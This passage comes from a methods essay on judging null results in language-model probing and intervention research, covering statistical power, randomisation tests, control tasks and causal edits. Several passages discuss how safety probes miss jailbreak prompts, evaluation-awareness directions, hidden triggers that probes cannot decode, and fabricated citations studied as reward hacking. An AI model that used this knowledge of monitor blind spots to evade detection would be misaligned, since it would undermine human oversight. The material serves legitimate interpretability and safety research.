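Panthi and Abdelfattah also varied the warnings. Restoring the list of alternative tools to a stripped-down warning raised completion by 11.4 points, while adding diagnostic detail or changing the timing made no detectable difference. The minimum detectable effect for those null results was about 18 points. Such a design has only about a 43 percent chance of detecting an 11.4-point effect, so even if diagnostic detail mattered as much as the tool list, the experiment would probably have missed it. They acknowledge that these results do not establish equivalence.

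Another mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because only one exceeds the minimum detectable effect. If the threshold is 0.024, effects of 0.025 and 0.023 fall on opposite sides of it, though they are practically the same. Reblitz-Richardson made this mistake in an early analysis of patches restricted to the moral subspace. With 11 pairs of prompts, one patch exceeded its threshold and a comparison patch did not, which suggested that refusal relies on features outside the subspace. In a rerun with 23 pairs, the restricted patch reproduced about a third of the full patch's effect on refusal and about half of its effect on moral judgment. This supported only the weaker conclusion that the restricted patch moves refusal less than the full patch does. To claim that two effects differ, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference.

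The usual standard error is uninformative when an effect never occurs, because the formula gives zero. Suppose a researcher steers a model in 20 independent trials and never sees the target behaviour. If the true rate is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.14, so she can exclude rates above 14 percent. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, or 15 percent here, but it overstates the limit in very small samples. For example, it gives the 43 percent limit cited earlier for GPT-OSS-20B's 0 out of 7, while the exact calculation gives 35 percent. Excluding a rate as low as 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a success.

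### Items that are not independent

The sample size in all these calculations is the number of independent items. Researchers often build test sets by filling in templates, such as "The [profession] said that [pronoun] was tired". If a probe misclassifies one sentence from a template, it will probably misclassify others from the same template for the same reason, so twenty such sentences carry less information than twenty unrelated ones.

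The loss depends on the number of items per template, m, and on the correlation ρ between results from the same template. The sample behaves as if it were smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 400 items in the earlier example came from 20 templates with 20 sentences each, and ρ was 0.3. The factor is 6.7, so the 400 items carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The 90 percent interval for an accuracy of 0.52 widens to between 0.41 and 0.63, and the researcher can no longer rule out even the 10-point gain. If she had ignored the templates, she would have claimed absence without enough evidence.

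Panthi and Abdelfattah ran four models on the same 80 tasks in their main experiment. That makes 320 comparisons, but a task that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the others, so they resampled whole tasks and kept the four results for each task together.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined whether training a language model to follow instructions and please its users makes it invent more references. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of three models, taken from successive stages of training, and its main analysis used 42,845 answers. The design still had only 73 percent power for one of its registered hypotheses. The answers came from a dozen closely related models, and each question appeared many times. Naboulsi's statistical model therefore gives every question and every model version its own baseline, so that repeated answers are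 not counted as independent evidence.

The same repetition can also make a probe look better than it is. If sentences from one template appear in both the training and test data, the probe can succeed by recognising the template. Naboulsi trained a probe to tell real citations from invented ones and split the data by question, so that no question appeared in both sets. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.886.

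A second probe in that study shows that even a correct count of the items can be misleading. Naboulsi trained it to separate true statements from false ones and then applied it to the citations, where its AUC was 0.434. With several thousand citations, the standard error from sampling them is about 0.01, so 0.434 looks significantly worse than guessing. But Naboulsi also trained 20 probes on shuffled labels. Their AUCs ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, and 30 percent of them were at least as far from 0.5. Almost any fixed direction lines up a little with whatever distinguishes the two groups of citations, so the probe's score has to be compared with the scores of other directions.

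### How small a p-value can a randomisation test give?

Comparing a result with shuffled or randomised versions of the same analysis is called a randomisation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes one in which the network itself is randomised. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because their analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions it tested. To guard against the equivalent in neural networks, the paper replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, repeats the entire analysis, and does this B times. The p-value is

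p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 counts the real result as one of the draws, which keeps the false positive rate at or below its nominal level. It also means p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 random models and 0.0099 with 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT, an older language model, using probes for whether a film review is positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do clearly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. This is a null result about what training added. Probes can read sentiment from the trained model's activations, but they can also read it from a random network's, because those preserve enough of the input words.

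There were enough random draws to make a p-value of 0.0099 possible. If a trained model beats 90 of 100 random ones, it will beat roughly 900 of 1,000, and p will stay near 0.1. More draws make the estimate of the model's rank more precise but don't improve the rank. The trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers. A larger set of reviews might confirm that advantage by making each score less noisy, but it would not remove the real differences between random networks.

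Resolution does become a problem when researchers test many layers and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by that number, so with 32 layers, each one needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The smallest possible p-value with B draws is 1/(B + 1), so no layer can pass with fewer than 639 draws, however strong the effect, and running only 100 guarantees a null result. In the same paper, probes for parts of speech beat the random models only in BERT's middle layers, with each layer judged separately. None of BERT's 12 layers could have passed with 100 draws and a Bonferroni correction.

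Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by testing only the highest score across the 32 layers. For each random draw, they run the analysis on every layer and keep the highest score. They then compare the highest real score with these maximums. Because every draw includes the search across layers, there is only one test, and the smallest possible p-value with 99 draws is 0.01.

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* used this method to test whether any of 156 EEG measures varied consistently with the music listeners heard. The best measure had a consistency of 0.092, and in 400 permutations the largest value among the 156 was rarely that high (p = 0.02). Under a different correction, no measure was significant. The design had 80 percent power only for values of about 0.10 or more, so the researchers reported an upper bound instead of claiming the signal was absent.

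Having few data points can also limit how small the p-value can be. In the same study, the researchers edited sounds at four strengths and looked at how a model's predictions changed. An earlier version of the analysis averaged 80 recordings at each strength and computed a rank correlation across the four averages. Four points can fall in 24 orders, and two of those are perfectly monotonic, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. One correlation was a perfect 1.000 and still could not be significant. The researchers replaced the test with one that computes a separate slope for each of the 80 recordings.

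### Noisy labels and readouts

Random errors in the labels or in the measurement make an effect look smaller than it is. The reliability of a measure is the correlation one would expect between two independent measurements of the same thing, so a measure without noise has a reliability of 1. Noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

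Suppose the true correlation between an internal score and a model behaviour is 0.30. If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the expected observed correlation falls to about 0.19, and the sample needed for 80 percent power rises from about 85 examples to about 206. A study with 100 examples would then be far too small, although it would have been large enough if both measures were perfectly reliable.

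If a fraction e of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a probe's measured advantage over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 20 percent wrong labels, a probe that is right 60 percent of the time will appear to be right only 56 percent.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the formula estimates what the correlation would be without noise. This can show that a predictor did better than its raw correlation suggests. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, the best predictor of listeners' skin responses had a correlation of only 0.117. But the skin responses were so noisy that even a perfect predictor could have reached only 0.382, so the best predictor achieved 31 percent of the maximum. The baseline needs the same correction, and random combinations of the sound features reached up to 21 percent. The correction can't turn a null result into a positive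 one, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the estimate.

All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the comparison. If labels are worse in one condition than in the other, the error can hide an effect or create one. Naboulsi had reason to worry about this, because a language model with web access judged whether most of the citations existed, and its standards changed partway through. It called 37 percent of the first 16,500 citations fabricated, and 49 percent of the next 7,500. The share it judged without any checking rose from under 2 percent to 13 percent. The model later resumed checking, but the share it called fabricated stayed high. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the model was the likely cause of the increase.

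Naboulsi then tested whether the change had affected some conditions more than others, and found no sign that it varied with the stage of training (p = 0.83) and little sign that it varied with the wording of the prompt (p = 0.12). A third test, based on how much checking the judge did, found a clear difference between prompts, but Naboulsi gives it less weight because the amount of checking depends partly on the citation. The judge also re-examined 500 citations, and about one verdict in six changed. This check had only about 62 citations per prompt in each period, so Naboulsi claims only that it detected no difference between prompts at this level of power, which leaves the test for bad data inconclusive.

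### Would a larger sample help?

A larger sample can make up for random noise. Naboulsi had predicted that, as training progressed, fabrication would rise fastest on questions about obscure but real publications, where models would be most prone to inventing references. With 12 model versions and 73 percent power, the extra rise was not significant. The odds ratio was 1.09 per stage of training, with a 95 percent interval from 0.98 to 1.21, where 1 means no extra rise. Naboulsi then added three versions from the registered list, under a rule fixed before those versions had produced any answers. Power rose to 83 percent, and the odds ratio fell to 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01.

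The larger sample made the null result more informative, because the new interval rules out all but a very small extra rise. But power is below 80 percent at the strictest threshold the study's correction for multiple tests could impose, and the judge's random errors would tend to make any real difference look smaller. Naboulsi kept the 12-version analysis as the registered result and reported the larger one beside it, which prevents the extra data from serving as a second chance to find a significant result.

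More data would not have helped Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment was meant to compare refusal and moral judgment by the share of a full patch's effect that a restricted patch reproduces. Each share is calculated by dividing by the full patch's effect, which for refusal on Llama was close to zero because of the ceiling effect described earlier. Dividing by such a small number gives very unstable results, and the interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Since each share would normally lie between 0 and 1, that interval excludes almost nothing.

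Before deciding whether to rerun the experiment with more prompts, Reblitz-Richardson used the variation in the existing results to draw up a power table, which shows the minimum detectable effect for a range of sample sizes. The calculation took an afternoon and did not require running the model. No feasible sample was large enough, because a bigger sample would have measured the denominator more precisely but left it close to zero. Reblitz-Richardson discarded the affected results and turned to the reverse intervention, which removes harmful content from a request and so gives refusal room to fall.

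On OLMo-3, where refusal could still change, Reblitz-Richardson increased the number of prompt pairs from 23 to 42. The interval for the share of the refusal effect narrowed by about a third. The comparison between refusal and judgment remained unresolved (interval −0.07 to 0.39), as expected from the power table for 42 pairs.

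## When a probe finds nothing: wrong place, wrong form or wrong question

A probe may miss a property that the model represents, even with plenty of clean examples and a method that has passed a positive control. The researcher may have probed the wrong layer or token, or defined the property in a way that doesn't match the model's representation. Each fault has its own repair test, but the test can rule it out only for the layers, prompts or labels it covered.

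### Layer, token position and prompt

A linear probe's accuracy can fall and then rise again as depth increases. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes at every layer to recover the identity of the current token. The probes did well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so the information must have been somewhere in the middle layers, in a form or at a position that the probe read poorly. A researcher who probed only a middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model had discarded the token's identity.

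The obvious test is to probe every layer, and often several positions too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before a model starts its answer to predict whether it would succeed. It chose the layer, regularisation strength and token position together by five-fold cross-validation. If the property is unreadable everywhere, all the scores in such a search are near chance and it picks a layer more or less at random. Choosing the layer on a positive control avoids this. If the null result then persists at every layer, the choice of layer does not explain it, at least for that kind of probe and that token.

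Token position can matter even more. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined probes that read the last token of a prompt to detect harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe missed 250 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in other text. In the 87 prompts where the researchers could find the original request word for word, the probe's peak score over the request was 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B showed the same pattern. Harmful requests without the wrapping scored between 0.93 and 0.98 at Llama's last token, so the wrapping, as well as the position, had hidden the signal.

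The comparison slightly favors the peak score, because a peak over many tokens tends to exceed the score at any one of them. A fair comparison would also include the peak score over harmless text. The researchers could not locate a request in about two thirds of the missed prompts on Llama, so nobody knows whether the same repair would work for those.

The best position to probe depends on the property. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that signs of a wrong answer were concentrated at the tokens that state the answer and were weaker at the end of the generated text, where a researcher might naturally look.

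Sometimes a researcher can rule out a position without training a probe. In most current language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts first differ at the twentieth token, their activations at the tenth are the same, so no probe at that position can distinguish the prompts.

Prompt wording is harder to search, because there is no complete list of wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers obtain such a direction by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that look like ordinary use. The study used six framings of each kind, combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text, and tested whether larger models scored higher across four sizes of Qwen2.5. One pair gave a correlation of +0.94 with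 model size, another gave −0.82, and a third gave −0.02, which a researcher who had chosen only that pair would have reported as a null result.

Four models are very few for a correlation, but sampling noise in the test items doesn't explain the differences. When the study split the items in half, the slope for a given pair of framings was much the same in both halves (a reliability of 0.874). Adding items would therefore not fix the measurement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the study estimated that the reliability of the models' ranking would reach only 0.021 with one pair of framings and unlimited items, but 0.541 with unlimited framings. Researchers can test whether the wording caused a null result by repeating the analysis with several independently written prompts and reporting every score. A null result in all of them makes an unlucky wording less likely, although another wording could still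 reveal the property.

### Nonlinear encodings and undertrained probes

The usual test for a nonlinear encoding is to replace the linear probe with a small neural network. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a series of decoders on 72 combinations of six models and 12 tasks. The simplest was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal activation to see which tokens come out as most likely. It worked in 61 combinations. The tuned lens, which first corrects the scale and offset of each dimension, recovered one more, and a probe with a hidden layer recovered another five. None of the decoders worked on the remaining five.

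The paper attributes the five recovered by the hidden layer to nonlinear encoding. That may be right, but a correction of scale and offset is much more restricted than an ordinary linear probe, which can learn any direction. Some of the five might be encoded linearly, along directions that the model's output layer does not use. The same doubt applies to the "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which is a small network's accuracy minus the logit lens's. To show that an encoding is nonlinear, a researcher has to compare the network with a linear probe trained on the same examples.

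If the small network fails too, some nonlinear encodings remain possible. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a worst case, in which the trigger for a behaviour resembles a pseudorandom function, a rule that looks random to anyone without its key. A flexible probe can memorise the training examples perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new ones, because doing better would break standard assumptions in cryptography. The paper notes that nonlinear probes may succeed on simpler triggers. A null result from a nonlinear probe therefore rules out only the encodings that the probe could have learned from the number of examples it was trained on.

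Having too few training examples is a separate problem from having too few test examples. A probe has thousands of weights, and it fits them badly without enough training data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, report a case where this must have happened. They used probes to estimate how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains once its vector is known. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with vectors from BERT, which take the sentence into account, but only 0.23 bits with fastText vectors, which depend on the word alone. Yet BERT's vectors can't carry less information about the part of speech than fastText's, as long as no two BERT vectors are identical, because each one then determines which word it came from, and the fastText vector is computed from that word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to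 the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set. BERT also did worse than fastText in four more of the eleven languages and tied with it in another.

A learning curve can show whether a probe had too little training data. The researcher trains the probe on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them, and tests each version on the same held-out set. If accuracy is still rising at the end, the probe needed more data. A curve that stays flat at chance suggests that somewhat more data would not have helped, but much more still might, since a probe can stay at chance for a while before it starts to learn.

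### Othello and the wrong labels

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To test whether the model represented the state of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

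Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20.4 percent at every layer, compared with 26.7 percent for probes on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. When they added a hidden layer to the probes, the error rate fell to 1.7 percent. The extra layer barely helped on the random network, which suggests that the probe was not computing the whole board from the list of moves on its own.

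In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the question, from whether a disc was black or white to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error at any layer |
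|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear, random network | Black, white, empty | 26.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear, random network | Black, white, empty | 25.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
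| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

c = m × t

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, so it can't compute a product. The direction that stands for "mine" means black on half of the turns and white on the other half, and when the researcher pools all the turns, the two cancel out. A hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

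The linear probes' poor score fits this account. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of about 47 percent in Li and colleagues' data, so about 47 percent of squares hold a disc. A probe that could tell which squares were empty but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 23.5 percent of all squares. The linear probes had roughly that error rate, so they had probably learned which squares were occupied and very little about colour.

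Training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's is a simple test that would have exposed the problem. Within each set t is constant, so colour becomes linearly decodable. More generally, when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, it is worth looking for a second variable that reverses the meaning of the label.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes could read the "mine" and "yours" labels, with accuracy rising from 90.8 percent at the first layer to 99.5 percent in the later ones. Nanda and colleagues added the directions they had found to the model's activations, which changed its moves to fit the altered board. The change in moves is better evidence than probe accuracy that the new labels match what the model computes with.

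The original null result was correct for the labels that Li and colleagues tested. Their nonlinear probe kept them from claiming that the model had no representation of the board, but they drew the wrong conclusion about its form. Relabelling is the least complete of these repair tests. Othello-GPT has only eight layers to try, but a board can be described in any number of ways, so a null result that persists rules out only the descriptions that have been tested.

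### When the probe does the work

In Othello, the nonlinear probe computed a disc's colour from simpler variables that the model represents. With enough capacity and data, a probe can do much more of the computation itself, and may learn a task from little more than the identity of each word. A researcher who responds to a null result by training ever stronger probes will probably get a positive result eventually, but that result may not reveal much about the model.

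Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Shuffling the labels of individual examples would have left the probe nothing to learn. They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model, and measured selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

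| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it could memorise nearly all the random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting in neural networks, did not help (selectivity 4.1), but cutting the hidden layer to ten units did.

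Control tasks can also change how a null result is interpreted. Hewitt and Liang used the large nonlinear probe to compare ELMo's second layer with an untrained network. Accuracy was 97.0 for ELMo and 97.1 for the untrained network, so training seemed to have added nothing, but selectivity was 8.8 for ELMo and 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied on word identity, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe on that layer must have used other information to reach the same accuracy.

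A high score on the control task can also strengthen a null result. It means the probe could learn an arbitrary mapping from these activations, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its failure on the real task.

Requiring selectivity can turn a positive result into a null one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* rightly rejected six apparent successes as evidence that the activations held the answer, because the probe did about as well on the control task. But the information may still be there, since a probe that can solve the task by memorising gives no evidence either way.

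The control task also has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

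Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and the activations R, which is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the second term directly. A probe's average prediction loss on new data, measured in bits, estimates a number that is at least as large, and therefore

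I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's loss)

On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, because a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound on the information the activations contain about a property. A probe that learns nothing shows only that the activations contain at least zero bits about it, which is always true, and even a strong probe's failure sets no upper limit.

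Pimentel and colleagues go further, arguing that if every sentence produces distinct activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A strict claim that BERT lacks information about a property would then be false whenever a reader could determine that property from the text. (This relies on BERT's activations at each word depending on the whole sentence; in a model that reads from left to right, activations at earlier positions contain no information from later words.) Researchers usually want to know whether the information is easy to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of that.

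They also dispute the reading of ELMo's second layer. They think the nonlinear probe's failure to find an advantage there shows that researchers need a better probe, and that the advantage the linear probe found shows only that the information is more accessible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem with control tasks. Its probe, which adds a learned prompt to the model, reached 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although another comparison had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags measures the probe alone. If it did, the probe should learn the tags equally well from any model.

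*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise a great deal therefore has a higher total.

Researchers who favor linear probes and those who favor stronger ones seem to be answering different questions. A failed linear probe is informative if the researcher cares about what later layers can easily use. A failed strong probe shows that a more powerful decoder didn't extract the information either. It makes sense to try the linear probe first and the strong one second, with a control task for each, and to report which of them failed.

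### A full chain: *Before the Choice*

*Before the Choice*, whose null result opened this account, then tested its probe in two further stages. Its author, Sion, gave the language model Gemma-4-31B-it written descriptions of small mazes. At the start of each maze, the model chose path A or path B, each of which led through several labelled states to a reward. Sion then used the probe to read the model's activations just before the answer.

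In stage one (H1), the probe had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidate labels. The mazes came in pairs, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both, so independent guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs (0.028). On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. This showed that simple cues in the text revealed some of the answer, and that the probe had not picked up even those.

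Sion had committed to using the test set only once, so the search for the cause relied on the development data.

**Stage two (H1b).** The first check was whether the probe could read information the model certainly had. Simple linear probes read the model's choice from the activations with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, but the original probe could not identify even the first state on the chosen path, whose label was printed in the prompt. Because the original probe failed this positive control, its null result in stage one was not evidence about the rejected path.

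The probe failed because of how it represented the candidates. It compared the activation before the answer with a fixed vector for each label, taken from the model's input embeddings without any context. Because the labels were arbitrary strings, these vectors could not link them to the maze. Sion replaced the vectors with the activations at the point where the model reads each label. The new probe identified the first state on the chosen path with about 0.96 accuracy. In about 69 percent of maze pairs, it identified the second state on the rejected path in both mazes.

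The probe's score of 0.688 on pairs after the repair does not establish that the model represents the path it rejects. Each maze had only two states at the second level, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the state on the chosen path could find the other by elimination. Sion built a control that did this, and it scored 0.818. A larger sample could not have separated the two explanations, because both predicted the same answer in every maze. Sion therefore cancelled a new confirmatory test that had already been prepared.

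In stage three (H1c), new mazes removed the shortcut. The rejected path now split into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The probe had to identify the one with the reward. Each maze had a partner in which the two continuations swapped roles, while the model's choice, the candidate labels and the text of the chosen path stayed the same.

In the main condition, the swapped lines came after both candidate labels. Activations depend only on earlier text, so the candidate vectors had to be identical in the two mazes, and Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit. A decoder given only the choice, the candidates and their vectors therefore receives the same input in both mazes and has to give the same answer. The correct answers differ, so it can be right in at most one maze, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. Adding random guesses doesn't raise this limit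 on average. An accuracy reliably above 0.5 would have to come from the activation just before the answer, the only part of the probe's input that could have changed.

Sion originally planned to compare the fraction of pairs in which both answers were right with 0.25, the chance of getting both right with two independent coin tosses. But a probe's two answers need not be independent. The probe might detect that something in the maze has changed and switch its answer, even if it can't detect which answer is right.

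| Behaviour of a decoder with no real information | Both mazes right | Accuracy per maze |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently each time | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always repeats its answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always switches its answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a simulation of the last case, the planned test produced a false positive every time. The accuracy per maze is 0.5 in all three cases, so Sion adopted that measure before collecting the data. The revised test subtracts 0.5 from the average accuracy of each family of related mazes, then randomly reverses the signs of these differences to see how large an average would arise by chance. In simulations, its false positive rate stayed just below the intended 2.5 percent.

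The first run gave an accuracy of 0.479 on the rejected path, but the probe again failed its positive control, which was to identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. Its accuracy on the control was 0.399, and the required level was 0.80. The causes were the choice of layer and the amount of training data. Sion had selected the layer by how well the probe read the rejected path, and since those scores were all close to chance, the selection was close to random. A different layer gave 0.752 on the control. With about 218, 421 and 852 training mazes, accuracy on the control was 0.394, 0.621 and 0.752, and still rising.

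Sion added 3,000 mazes and chose the layer using the positive control alone. On new families, that control now scored 0.886. A second positive control, for the continuation of the chosen path, scored 0.756. For the rejected path, the probe scored 0.521 across 141 families (p = 0.18), with a 95 percent interval from 0.480 to 0.557.

By this point, the tests had addressed several rival explanations. The probe could read labels, it had enough data for the positive controls, and the candidate vectors could not supply the answer. The interval also makes it very unlikely that the effect is as large as the one for the chosen path. Sion still reports only that the probe did not detect the rejected continuation.

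One reason is that the positive controls were easier than the target. The probe's score of 0.756 for the chosen path came from all versions of the mazes, including those where the candidate vectors could help. A closer match is the subset in which the vectors for the chosen path were also identical. The probe scored 0.712 on that subset, which suggests that it could have decoded such information without help from the vectors, but this result is based on 26 families that Sion selected after seeing the data.

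A general claim of absence is also hard to defend because the result changed with the order of the text. When the swapped lines came before the candidate labels, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 0.703. Sion then tried controls that lacked either the activation before the answer or the candidate vectors, and the strongest reached 0.517. So under some conditions, a probe that combines the activation with the candidate vectors can read which rejected continuation leads to the reward. This could reflect ordinary processing of the maze description and does not show that the model imagines the path.

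The study also covers only one model, one kind of maze and one kind of probe, and it excludes the mazes where the model chose wrongly. All of stage three was exploratory. A confirmatory test with about 600 new families would have had power of only about 0.35 if the true accuracy were 0.52, so Sion decided not to run it.

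## When an intervention changes nothing

When a probe succeeds, researchers usually intervene to see whether the model uses what the probe found, and quite often its behaviour doesn't change. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, describes this pattern in image classifiers. Probes rank highly selective units, which respond to one class of image and little else, as the most important, but ablating those units reduced accuracy only a little, and in some cases not at all. Ablating whole groups of units in four networks revealed only a weak relationship between the units that probes singled out and the units whose removal harmed performance.

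The tempting conclusion is that the model does not use the property. These are the main rival explanations:

- The edit was incomplete or too small, so the model could still read the property.
- The edit also damaged other properties, and the damage masked the effect.
- The edit came after the model had already used the property.
- Other components took over from the one that the researcher ablated.
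- In a steering experiment, the direction that reads the property best is a poor direction for changing it.

### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned the first two rivals into measurements. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the model's representation of the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes the representation of anything else. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a different quantity.)

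Both measurements need a validation probe, which the researchers train on separate data from the probe that guides the edit. After the edit, the validation probe reads the activations again and gives a probability to each value of the property. Call this distribution P, and call the distribution that a perfect edit would produce P*. The distance δ between them is 0 if they agree and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the edit is supposed to turn a singular subject into a plural one, P* puts all the probability on plural, and

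completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

If the edit is supposed to erase the property, P* is an even split between its k possible values. The largest possible distance is then smaller, so the formula rescales it:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P, P*)

Suppose the validation probe still assigns an 80 percent probability to a singular subject after an erasure. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4. Selectivity compares the validation probe's output for some other property before and after the edit. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity reliability. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is close to zero.

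They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where BERT has to fill in a verb that agrees with "boy". The target property was the number of the subject, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
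|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear, erases number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear, flips number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, flips number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, flips number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, flips number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Increasing the strength of an edit made it more complete until selectivity dropped, and no method scored well on both completeness and selectivity in every layer. The two erasure methods spared the other noun but left most of the target property in place. At a completeness of 0.33, the validation probe still assigned an average probability of about 83 percent to one grammatical number, singular or plural. If behaviour does not change after such an edit, the model may still be using the property.

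AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves activations across the decision boundary instead of projecting them onto it. At most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time. A researcher whose erasure has no effect can therefore rerun the experiment with AlterRep, using the directions she already has. The nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so a linear edit that fails in a middle layer may fail because of the method.

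Erasure may also have scored low because the validation probes misclassified the activations it produces. Every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probes were not trained on activations with number erased. Canby and colleagues think this explanation is likely, and attribute the problem more to the idea of erasing a property than to the particular methods. I would not rely on a null result from erasure under either explanation, because the property may have survived, or the model may have received activations unlike any it normally processes. The study covers one model and two yes-or-no properties, so the scores may not hold for larger models.

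An intervention with low selectivity usually produces spurious effects. It can also hide a real effect, for example when its side effects push the outcome in the opposite direction or change a control as much as the target.

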